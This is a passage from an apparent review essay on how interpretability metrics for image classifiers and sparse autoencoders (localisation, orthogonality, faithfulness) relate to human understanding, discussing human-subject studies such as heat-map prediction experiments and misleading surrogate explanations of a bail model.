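Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used a task closer to prediction. They analysed answers from 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw heat maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which mostly traces the edges of important features. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants studied three photographs with their heat maps. They then estimated how often the network labels that kind of object correctly, and picked which of six further photographs it would get right.

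People with Grad-CAM made the most accurate estimates, with an average error of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. But all three groups were poor at picking photographs, with error rates of 37% to 40%, where guessing would give 50%. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. Guided Backpropagation, however, scored best on four of the seven automatic metrics. One of these was localisation, where it put 44% of its brightness inside the box, while Grad-CAM put 39%, the lowest share.

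The ranking of the methods may partly reflect how their maps were displayed. Grad-CAM's maps appeared on top of the photograph, LIME's showed the photograph only faintly, and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. Every participant could see the original photograph above the map, but matching the two takes effort, so Grad-CAM may have had an unfair advantage.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each method, people estimated more accurately when a map scored better. When the energy score was 10 percentage points higher, estimates were about 1.4 points closer to the truth for Grad-CAM and about 1.8 points closer for Guided Backpropagation. For LIME the link was weaker and not significant. The researchers conclude that localisation was the metric most closely associated with people's accuracy.

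That is the best evidence here in favour of localisation, but it is fragile. There were only 12 kinds of object, so each metric had only 12 average values, however many people took part. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between kinds of object, which makes chance patterns look more significant than they are. Object size could also explain the link. An object that fills the photograph has a large box, and almost any map will put most of its brightness inside that box. If people also find it easier to judge the network on such photographs, the energy score will track their accuracy even if the map's placement didn't help them.

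Kares and colleagues measured compactness with sparseness and entropy, taking a low value of either to mean a concise map, but the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. One of the scales is probably reversed, since sparseness scores usually rise as a map becomes more concentrated, and the highest score, 0.81, belongs to the thin lines of Guided Backpropagation. If so, more compact maps went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, contrary to the paper's interpretation. For Grad-CAM, the entropy result would still link more compact maps to worse estimates. Compactness may help with some kinds of map and not with others, but neither study made a map more compact while keeping the rest of it the same.

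### High scores for ignoring the network

The similar results for Grad-CAM and the map that ignored the classifier point to the main weakness of localisation scores. A program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph will usually find the labelled one, so it will do well at the pointing game for any network, even one that relies entirely on twigs. An accurate map of that network would highlight the twig and score zero.

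The Oregon State group ran into this problem with ExcitationBP, the tool that produced the XNN's concept maps. ExcitationBP is biased towards strong edges, but according to the retrospective, it scored high on the pointing game because the object is usually the part of the picture with strong edges.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed checks to catch such maps. One replaces the network's trained settings with random numbers, which erases what it has learned, and then makes the heat map again. Another makes the map from a network trained on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the original network learned. They also pointed out that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produce maps very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that needs no training data or labels. Guided Backpropagation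 came first on localisation in Kares and colleagues' comparison.

Passing the test with random settings is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passes it, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but its maps can still miss what the network uses. The retrospective describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Grad-CAM's coarse maps highlighted the chest, but a sharper method, iGOS++, sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image. Further tests confirmed that the network could classify some patients from the character alone. A localisation score based on a box around the lungs would have favoured the Grad-CAM maps, even though they did not reveal this fault.

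People trying to predict a network seem to need a map of that network. According to Müller, participants in the experiment with stand-out maps from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* predicted the network worse with those maps than with no map. A localisation score can't detect this difference because it compares the map only with the object, not the network.

### When the true cue is known

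Localisation scores make more sense when the researcher knows what the network relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) ensured this by planting the cue themselves. They took photographs of two easily confused birds, such as two species of tern, and assigned the labels at random, so nothing about the birds could predict the label. Then they altered every photograph that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that gets nearly all of these labels right must be relying on the alteration.

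They then calculated what share of each map's total brightness fell in the region the alteration could affect. This is essentially the energy score with the box around the true cue instead of the bird. An accurate map should score close to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues tested five heat-map methods on the 70 networks, out of 100, that reached an accuracy above 95%. No method consistently scored close to 100%. The best was SHAP, which treats the parts of the input as players in a game and divides the credit for the output among them. It averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% a random map would score. The heat maps did poorly, but the results show that a localisation score can expose bad explanations if the region is in the right place.

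A simpler approach needs no new training. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) builds on a method in which researchers tile four photographs of different classes into a mosaic and check whether the map for "goldfinch" highlights only the goldfinch photograph. This assumes that most of the evidence for a class is in the photograph with that label, which is plausible but less certain than it would be with a planted watermark.

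Even when researchers plant a cue, a network may not use all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An accurate map would leave out the centre and so would score lower on a metric such as IoU. To know exactly which pixels mattered, they also set the network's weights by hand. This problem affects Zhou and colleagues' score less because it only requires the highlight to fall inside the region, not to fill it.

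Researchers can also use a planted cue to test the people reading the maps. In an experiment described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), researchers knew approximately which of two concepts mattered more to each network. They showed 50 people sets of four images with their heat maps and asked which concept was more important. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

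## Do people understand more when concepts are uncorrelated?

Unlike locality, which is a property of a single map, orthogonality is about how concepts relate to one another. Researchers use "orthogonality" for several different comparisons, and a set of concepts can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three ways for concepts to be separate

Map correlation compares where two concepts' heat maps fall in the image. Activation correlation compares how strongly two concepts respond from one image to the next, regardless of where in the image they respond. The third comparison is the angle between the concepts' directions in the network. A layer outputs a list of numbers, and a concept's direction is the pattern of change in those numbers associated with the concept. The cosine of the angle is 0 when two directions are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. For sparse autoencoders,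 *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a feature's activation as how much the input uses it and its direction as what it represents.

Suppose one concept responds to red on a bird's forehead and another to stripes on the forehead. Four photographs show every combination:

| Photograph | Red | Striped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The activations have a correlation of 0, since red foreheads are as likely to have stripes as other foreheads. But in photograph 1 both maps highlight the same pixels, so a viewer who saw only that photograph couldn't tell the concepts apart. Even for the activations, the result depends on the measure. The XNN's pull-away term uses the cosine of the raw values, without subtracting their averages, and that cosine is 0.5 here.

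The angle between two concepts' directions also doesn't always show whether their activations are correlated. A wing detector and a feather detector might respond to nearly all the same photographs but use entirely different numbers in the layer, which puts their directions at right angles.

### Why separate concepts might help

An explanation has room for only a few concepts, so repeating one wastes space. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds an orthogonality penalty to discourage a model from learning several features for the same concept, such as "dog". *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) applies an orthogonality penalty to the weights of an image classifier's concept layer, also to reduce redundancy.

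Repetition also makes the contributions hard to interpret. Suppose the goldfinch XNN had learned golden feathers twice, as two concepts with equal values in every photograph. The estimated score would then depend only on the sum of their weights. The 63.1 points for golden feathers could appear as 31.6 and 31.5, or as 100 and −36.9, with no change in fidelity. In the second case, a viewer might conclude that one of the golden-feather maps counts against goldfinch. The less correlated two concepts are, the less their weights can shift in this way without changing fidelity. This argument concerns activations, so maps that don't overlap don't guarantee meaningful contributions.

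These are good reasons to expect separate concepts to help people, but researchers often assume the benefit. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, added a "concept orthogonal loss" to a classifier that predicts named concepts before it predicts a bird's species, and its accuracy on species rose from 83.6% to 84.1%. They take more accurate concept labels to mean better interpretability, but accuracy doesn't measure whether anyone understands the classifier better.

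### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, build orthogonality into the network itself. Their module replaces a standard step that rescales a layer's values. It first whitens the values:

whitened values = W × (values − their average), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Σ is the table of covariances between the layer's channels. After whitening, every channel has the same spread and no two have any correlation.

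Whitened data stay whitened when the axes are rotated, so Chen and colleagues can choose a rotation that people can interpret. They collect example pictures of each concept, such as airplanes, beds and people, and rotate the axes until the airplane pictures score as high as possible on one axis, the bed pictures on another, and so on. Training alternates between this step and the network's ordinary task.

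The module treats every position in every picture as a separate data point, so it also decorrelates the coarse maps of where each concept responds, but only across the whole dataset. Two concepts can still appear together in a single picture. For example, a photograph of a person in bed scores high on both the "person" and "bed" axes.

Whitening separated the concepts. Pictures of two different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 in a whitened one. Training the network to recognise the concepts without whitening left the similarity at about 0.74. Accuracy at naming scenes stayed within one percentage point of the original networks' accuracy.

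Chen and colleagues measured interpretability by the "purity" of each axis, meaning how often a picture of, say, an airplane scores higher on the airplane axis than a picture of something else. Their axes were generally purer than those of rival methods, but this measure doesn't test whether a person would read an axis correctly. When they put the module at the network's second layer, the "airplane" axis picked out white or grey objects on a blue background, and a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. At the sixteenth layer, the top pictures for "airplane" were airplanes. Chen and colleagues reasonably see the early-layer result as a discovery about what the network represents at that depth, but a person has to look at the pictures as well as the label to make that discovery.

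### Penalties in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders usually have far more features than there are numbers in the layer, so their directions can't all be at right angles. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) calls strict orthogonality unattainable for this reason and uses an approximate version. The approximation can be very close. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained 20,480 features on a layer of 1,280 numbers in the language model GPT-2 large. By the Welch bound, the typical cosine between that many directions could be as low as 0.027, which is within two degrees of a right angle.

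Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise pairs of features whose directions have a high cosine, aiming to fix two faults. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a specialised feature activates instead. A "bird" feature might not activate for goldfinches because a "goldfinch" feature does, and someone who had learned what the "bird" feature means would wrongly expect it to activate. In feature composition, independent features merge, so that "red" and "round" become "red and round". They report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features than ordinary sparse autoencoders. Less absorption should make features easier to predict, but these scores are all automatic, so a test with people would have to confirm it.

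Levinson's penalty is less direct. A second, much smaller autoencoder tries to rebuild each feature's direction from a few shared parts, and the main autoencoder is penalized for every direction that is easy to rebuild. The best setting reduced how often features were active together by 7.5%, but increased the error in rebuilding the layer by 9.3%. The strongest penalty instead made features 2.6% to 3.8% more likely to be active together. Levinson suggests that the penalty forced directions apart even where their similarity reflected something real in the data.

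A language model, not people, judged these features. It tested a written description of each one by trying to tell real examples from altered ones, with a score of 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6% of the features improved.

Levinson's own examples don't clearly favour separation. The ordinary autoencoder had a single feature for the word "too", which scored 0.727. The new autoencoder had one feature for "too" meaning "excessively", which scored 0.681, and another for "too" meaning "also", which scored 0.174. The new features separated the word's meanings but were harder to describe than the original. This may be because it is very easy to check whether a word is "too", but takes more judgement to tell which sense is meant. If so, either purer features can be harder to explain, or the test rewards simple descriptions of mixed features.

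The best evidence for a practical benefit comes from editing a model. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) put an autoencoder with an orthogonality penalty inside a small language model and retrained the model around it. They then swapped the features for men's first names while the model solved arithmetic problems, to see whether it would replace a name such as "Mike" with another of the 12 names. Over 3,960 trials, the new name appeared 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. In one case, they replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and solved the problem correctly.

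This supports the idea that orthogonal features are easier to change one at a time, though the benefit was uneven. With the two weaker penalties, the rest of the model's text changed more than it did with no penalty. More importantly for human understanding, standard interpretability scores stayed the same at every strength of penalty, and Miller and colleagues had no human participants.

A low cosine may be more useful as a sign that an autoencoder has separated features correctly than as a training target. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with known true features. An autoencoder that allowed too many or too few active features at once mixed correlated features, which raised the cosines between its directions. The cosines were lowest when the number of active features was right. Pushing the cosines down wouldn't necessarily unmix the features, and Levinson's result with the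 strongest penalty is a reason not to assume it would.

### One concept that means two things

Measuring orthogonality may not reveal a fault within a single concept, such as the XNN concept that marked different things on male and female downy woodpeckers. The team's retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, explains the problem with six examples of one class. Three have feature A and the other three have feature B, and the network can recognise the class from either feature.

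For the woodpeckers, suppose there are three males with a red spot, three females with some other mark, and a classifier that gives all six a score of 40:

| Photographs | Red spot (A) | Other mark (B) | "A or B" | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three males | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Three females | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

A surrogate with separate concepts calculates 40 × A + 40 × B, and one with the merged concept calculates 40 × (A or B). Both give 40 for every bird, so fidelity is perfect either way, but merging leaves a concept free for something else. The merged concept duplicates nothing, so orthogonality doesn't get worse.

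A score based on activation correlation could even favour merging. Among these six birds, A is present exactly when B is absent, so the two separate concepts have a correlation of −1. The XNN's training discourages merging somewhat, because the XNN has to reconstruct parts of the network's layer and "A or B" loses the difference between the sexes. But the logarithm in the loss lets the XNN reconstruct some of the layer's numbers poorly with only a small penalty, and these may include the numbers that encode the spot.

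People see "A or B" as two things. Someone who had studied only males would call the concept "red spot" and expect the network to give a female a low score. Her predictions would be wrong for every female, even though the explanation had excellent fidelity and orthogonality.

The retrospective attributes the failure to the way networks pack several natural features into one compact unit. A better loss would reward purity, meaning that each concept explains one thing as people understand it. But neither distance between pixels nor distance between a network's internal values is a good guide to what people see as one thing, so the team asked people to group the maps in the naming study.

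### Concepts that belong together

Real concepts are often correlated, and forcing them apart can change what they mean. Suppose a network has a concept for wings and one for feathers, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. One way to decorrelate them is to keep "wings" and replace "feathers" with

new feathers = feathers − 0.8 × wings

The correlation is now 0. But a bird that scores 1 for wings and 0.8 for feathers gets 0 on the new concept, although the photograph is full of feathers. A fluffy chick with no visible wings, which scores −1 for wings and 0.8 for feathers, gets 1.6. The concept now means "more feathers than expected from the wings", which few people would guess from its name or its map. Other methods divide the adjustment between the concepts differently, but at least one concept must change.

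Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of "airplane" and "sky", and say that complete decorrelation may be too strong for some tasks. They suggest grouping concepts into broad topics, keeping the topics uncorrelated but allowing correlation within each one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder on a similar principle. The autoencoder chooses features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left unexplained. This favours orthogonality between levels of a hierarchy but allows overlap within a level.

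Correlation can also be worth showing to people. In Wittenmayer and colleagues' CFM, one concept is the "parent" of another if it is nearly always active in the image patches where the other is active. For example, "turtle" is the parent of "turtle shell". The parent's map has to overlap the child's, which would worsen a score like O1. Annotators rated how well these pairs went together, and Wittenmayer and colleagues describe the relationships as accurate.

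### A test with sliders

The closest test of this question with people comes from research on generative models, which turn a short list of numbers into an image or other data. Researchers call such a model disentangled if each number, or dimension, controls one true factor, such as size or rotation. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people a slider for each dimension, which changed the image immediately, and asked them to match a target. A question was complete when the image and target agreed by at least 90%, and people could skip it after trying for 30 seconds.

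Ross and colleagues used two artificial datasets, each generated from five known factors. dSprites consists of simple shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position, and Sinelines consists of straight lines with a wave added. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three models in random order. The "true" model had one slider per factor. An autoencoder had learned its own five dimensions without constraints on them, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) had learned them under a constraint that researchers widely believe makes them easier to interpret.

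The researchers compared the results with two disentanglement metrics, both scored from 0 to 1. The DCI score is high if each dimension is informative about only one factor. For each factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) is the share of information about that factor in the most informative dimension minus the share in the second most informative.

| Data and model | DCI | MIG | Questions completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
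|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, the metrics and people's completion rates ranked the models in the same order. This is more encouraging than most of the locality results, but the test was easy because Ross and colleagues deliberately included a perfect model and a bad one. The VAE is more informative because its DCI was 0.40 on both datasets, yet people found it nearly as hard as the autoencoder on dSprites and about as easy as the true model on Sinelines.

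One participant's comments suggest why. On Sinelines, the VAE had one slider for the line's slope and another for its height. On dSprites, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, which the participant found confusing. Two diagonals can be at right angles, just like horizontal and vertical, and they are also uncorrelated if horizontal and vertical position vary independently and by the same amount. Orthogonality therefore can't be used to distinguish the convenient pair of sliders from the confusing one. Whitening alone allows any rotation for the same reason, so Chen and colleagues needed labelled pictures to choose one.

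Ross and colleagues also tested models of handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true factors and the metrics don't apply. Each model had five dimensions and was tested with a separate group of 15 people. People completed 40% of the questions with the VAE and 62% with a version trained to make its dimensions statistically independent. This comparison comes closest to testing orthogonality itself, but judging by the published averages and spreads, the difference is of borderline statistical significance, even before any correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The independent version was also worse at reproducing digits, so it may have had a smaller range of images to search through, which would make a match by luck more likely. People completed 73% with a third version, which had extra training to put the digit's identity in its own dimension. In a separate group of ten people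 who talked through their reasoning, everyone found this version easier to understand than the plain autoencoder, largely because they could choose the digit directly.

A more conventional test gave a different result. People saw a single example and had to say whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high, with sets of example images for reference. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true model. Participants said they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant. Some questions about the true model were also nearly impossible, because a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one. If Ross and colleagues had run only this test, they might have concluded that disentanglement makes models harder to understand.

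Neither the slider study nor the gull study changed orthogonality on its own, but an experiment with sliders could do so fairly simply. One group could use a version of the true dSprites model in which the vertical slider also moves the shape a little to the right. The model could still draw the same shapes in the same places, but the two sliders would no longer be at right angles. A second group could use a version with both sliders turned by the same angle, which keeps them at right angles but loses the familiar "up" and "across". If the first group did worse than the second, the likely cause would be the lack of orthogonality. If both did equally badly, the problem would be unfamiliar concepts, which an orthogonality score would not detect.

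## Do people understand more when an explanation is faithful?

Faithfulness looks like a safer proxy for human understanding than locality or orthogonality, because an explanation that misdescribes a network should mislead people about it. A faithfulness score is a good proxy only if high-scoring explanations describe the network accurately and people predict the network's behavior better as the score rises. Researchers have found problems with both assumptions.

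### Matching outputs with the wrong feature

A surrogate can have high fidelity even if it and the network rely on different evidence. Goldfinches feed on teasels, which are tall, prickly plants. Suppose the bird network has learned to identify goldfinches by the teasel and ignores the bird. In the test photographs, every goldfinch is sitting on a teasel and no other bird is. A surrogate with the rule "red forehead means goldfinch" gives the same answer as the network for every photograph, so its fidelity is 100%.

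Now suppose a researcher collects 100 new photographs in which the forehead and the teasel sometimes come apart:

| Photographs | Red forehead | Teasel | Network's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Goldfinch | Goldfinch |
| 40 | No | No | Other | Other |
| 10 | Yes | No | Other | Goldfinch |
| 10 | No | Yes | Goldfinch | Other |

Fidelity drops to 80%, and the surrogate is wrong on all 20 photographs that have one feature without the other. Someone who had learned the surrogate's rule would make the same 20 mistakes. A forward simulation test on the original photographs would not have revealed the problem, because the person would have predicted every output correctly. A counterfactual test would reveal it, because if the researcher painted the forehead grey, the person would expect the output to change, and it wouldn't.

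Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value. They then tested whether such explanations win people's trust, using records of about 32,000 defendants in American courts. They asked 47 law students which of the 37 recorded features a model should use to predict whether someone released on bail will flee or commit another crime. All the students said race and gender should be left out, and their top choices for inclusion were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built a model that used race and gender and ignored the students' top two choices.

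The model was a short list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and find out what they thought of it. Other students saw one of three surrogates, which were also lists of rules. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in this stage, about ten per version.

| What students saw | Labels matching the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
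| Surrogate with race, gender and court history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with court history only | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogates without race and gender could still match the model because other features in the records carry much of the same information. Their fidelity was within two points of the surrogate that revealed the problem, so a designer choosing by fidelity would have had almost no reason to prefer one over another. The groups were small, but the gap between about 10% and 70% or more is hard to attribute to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

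The study measured whether students trusted the model, not whether they could predict its output. Still, a student who believed the last surrogate would presumably predict that changing a defendant's race makes no difference, and would sometimes be wrong. One remedy is to let people ask for more than one explanation. When six other students were able to explore how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, only one trusted it.

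### When the label hides the error

A concept explanation gives a person some concepts and a number for the importance of each. To measure its fidelity, a researcher must also decide how to combine these into an output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that the combination should be as simple as the one a reader would do mentally. A complicated surrogate can raise the measured fidelity of a bad explanation without helping the reader.

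They tested two existing checks of faithfulness on an image classifier. They made a perfect explanation by copying the weights of the network's last layer, then made its importance numbers random, and finally made its concepts random too. One check, from a method called ICE, gave the explanation with random importance numbers a perfect score because it never uses those numbers. The other, from ConceptSHAP, trains an extra network with a million adjustable settings to combine the concepts. Predictions made this way matched 9% of the classifier's labels for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the completely random one.

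Kumar and Ahuja's own check, SURF, multiplies each concept by its importance and adds up the results, much as the XNN does. It then compares the probabilities for every class, not only the top one:

distance = ½ × sum over classes of |network's probability − surrogate's probability|

The distance is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes. Suppose the network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.95 for goldfinch and 0.05 for canary, and the surrogate assigns it 0.40 for goldfinch, 0.30 for canary and 0.30 for siskin. Both predict goldfinch, but the distance is ½ × (0.55 + 0.25 + 0.30) = 0.55.

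Two real methods would also have looked almost equal if judged only by the share of unchanged labels, one of the two fidelity scores for the XNN. Explanations from ICE kept 98.9% of the classifier's labels but had an average distance of 0.63. A sparse autoencoder did best, with 99.2% of labels and a distance of 0.20.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods they tested is faithful. That is a strict verdict, since most of the methods find each class's concepts using only photographs of that class, and SURF also tests those concepts on photographs of other classes. Someone who only wants to predict the model's label may not care about the probabilities of the other classes, but they are needed to understand what would change the label from goldfinch to canary.

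### Deletion and insertion

A heat map usually comes with no surrogate, so researchers test its faithfulness by changing the picture. To compute the deletion score, they remove pixels, starting with those the map marks as most important, and track the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop sharply early on. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against pixels removed, so lower is better.

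Suppose two maps of the goldfinch photograph give these curves:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Map A scores better because the pixels it ranks highest matter more to the network. For the insertion score, the computer instead starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first. Confidence should rise early, so a larger area is better.

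Neither score needs anyone to outline the bird, and both depend on the network, which makes them an improvement on the pointing game.

Deletion scores can mislead because removing pixels may lower the network's confidence by making the picture strange rather than by taking away evidence, as with Shitole and colleagues' blacked-out photographs. Some heat-map methods search directly for the pixels whose removal lowers confidence fastest, and this search can find an adversarial mask, such as a scatter of specks over the sky and the twig that happens to disrupt the network's calculations. Removing 2% of the pixels could then take confidence from 0.90 to 0.05 and produce an excellent deletion score, even though the specks show nothing about why the network recognised a goldfinch. Insertion gives some protection, since adding the same specks to a blank picture would usually restore very little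 confidence.

Kumar and Ahuja make a similar objection to deleting concepts. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and it can leave the network's internal values in a state that no real photograph would produce. They also cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature. Retraining the network after each removal adapts it to the damaged pictures, but the test then no longer evaluates the original network.

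### Choosing the winner

The way a researcher removes parts of the input can also determine which method scores best. Ju, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), using a model that judges whether a film review is positive. They compared three methods for scoring the importance of words. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives. HEDGE scores a phrase by blanking out the rest of the sentence.

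They then scored all three methods with a standard measure of how much the output changes, and varied only how the test altered the sentence. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words | Blank out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

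Each method beat the others on the test that most resembled its own procedure, and the same three methods won under a second formula. Ju and colleagues argue that a removal test is itself an explanation method, so the score measures how similar the two methods are. They advise against using such tests to compare methods at all. One could also draw the milder conclusion that winning under one kind of removal is little evidence that a method is more faithful, but doing well under several kinds would be some evidence.

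Newer work still relies on these scores. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduced LAD, a method in which a language model proposes named concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears", before the computer looks for them in the network. On 500 kinds of everyday image, LAD had the best score for inserting concepts (0.973, compared with 0.952 for a rival called FACE), but FACE had the best score for deleting them (0.939, compared with 0.902). On photographs of the retina, LAD had the best deletion score. Akash and colleagues attribute FACE's lead in deletion on everyday images to a difference in design, not a fault in LAD. They may be right, but the scores still don't give designers a single ranking of the methods.

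Their results also show that fidelity can be a poor measure of faithfulness. When they let the computer learn its own concepts instead of fixing them to the named ones, the rebuilt network still gave the same label as the original every time, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) notes that other researchers have questioned how trustworthy faithfulness metrics are, and recommends against using faithfulness as the only criterion. It also mentions Quantus, a software package with more than 30 explanation metrics. With so many to choose from, a researcher can probably find one that favours almost any method.

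### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues ran the largest test of whether faithfulness scores predict human understanding. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from the 723 who passed checks for attention and comprehension. Each person worked on one of three problems.

- **Husky or wolf.** The network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Half of the outputs that people saw were wrong.
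- **Leaves.** The network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** This was an ordinary ImageNet classifier on a pair of classes that it often confuses. Again, half of the outputs were wrong.

Each problem had eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no explanations, and another saw control maps of whatever stands out in a picture. The other six groups each saw maps from a different method. Saliency marks the pixels where a tiny change would alter the network's score the most. Gradient × Input multiplies this sensitivity by the pixel's value, Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad averages it over several noisy copies. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the score. The sixth method was Grad-CAM.

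In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the network's outputs. All but the group without explanations also saw a map for each image. Everyone then predicted the outputs for seven new images without maps, so they had to apply what they had learned. They could look back at the five examples, so the task depended less on memory.

The result is a ratio, which Colin and colleagues call Utility:

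Utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

A Utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. With Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, people scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three rounds, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which combine into an overall Utility of 1.34. Asterisks in the table mark methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

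| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heat maps can clearly help. The best one raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on huskies and wolves and by about 10 on leaves. No method beat the baseline on foxes. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a 5-point gain there, but most estimated gains were below 1 point, so a missed benefit seems unlikely.

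Utility scores are hard to compare across problems because they are divided by people's accuracy without the maps. That accuracy was already about 75% on leaves, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only about 1.33. The drop from 1.34 on huskies to 1.13 on leaves therefore overstates how much less the maps helped.

The order of the methods also changed. Saliency tied for last on huskies and wolves but for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the order depends on the size of the cue. Snow covers a large area, which suits the coarse blobs of Grad-CAM and Occlusion, while the veins and edges of a leaf need a finer map. If they are right, no fixed ranking of methods by quality could predict which one will help on a given task.

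### Did faithfulness predict Utility?

Colin and colleagues compared each method's Utility with its deletion score. They describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative, because some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The deletion scores also didn't explain why maps failed on the foxes. Insertion and a third faithfulness score, μFidelity, didn't predict Utility any better.

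The study compared six methods, which is too few to support their claim that a focus on faithfulness seems, alarmingly, to come at the expense of usefulness. With six points, a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The results make a very close link between deletion and Utility unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

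It also tested deletion scores, which are a flawed measure of faithfulness. A faithful map could score poorly because of how the computer removed the pixels.

Visual complexity did slightly better. Colin and colleagues estimated it from the size of each map as a JPEG file, since simpler pictures compress to smaller files. On huskies and wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful, and the correlation was strong. On leaves, the result was inconclusive. The fox maps were about as complex as the others, so complexity doesn't explain why those maps failed.

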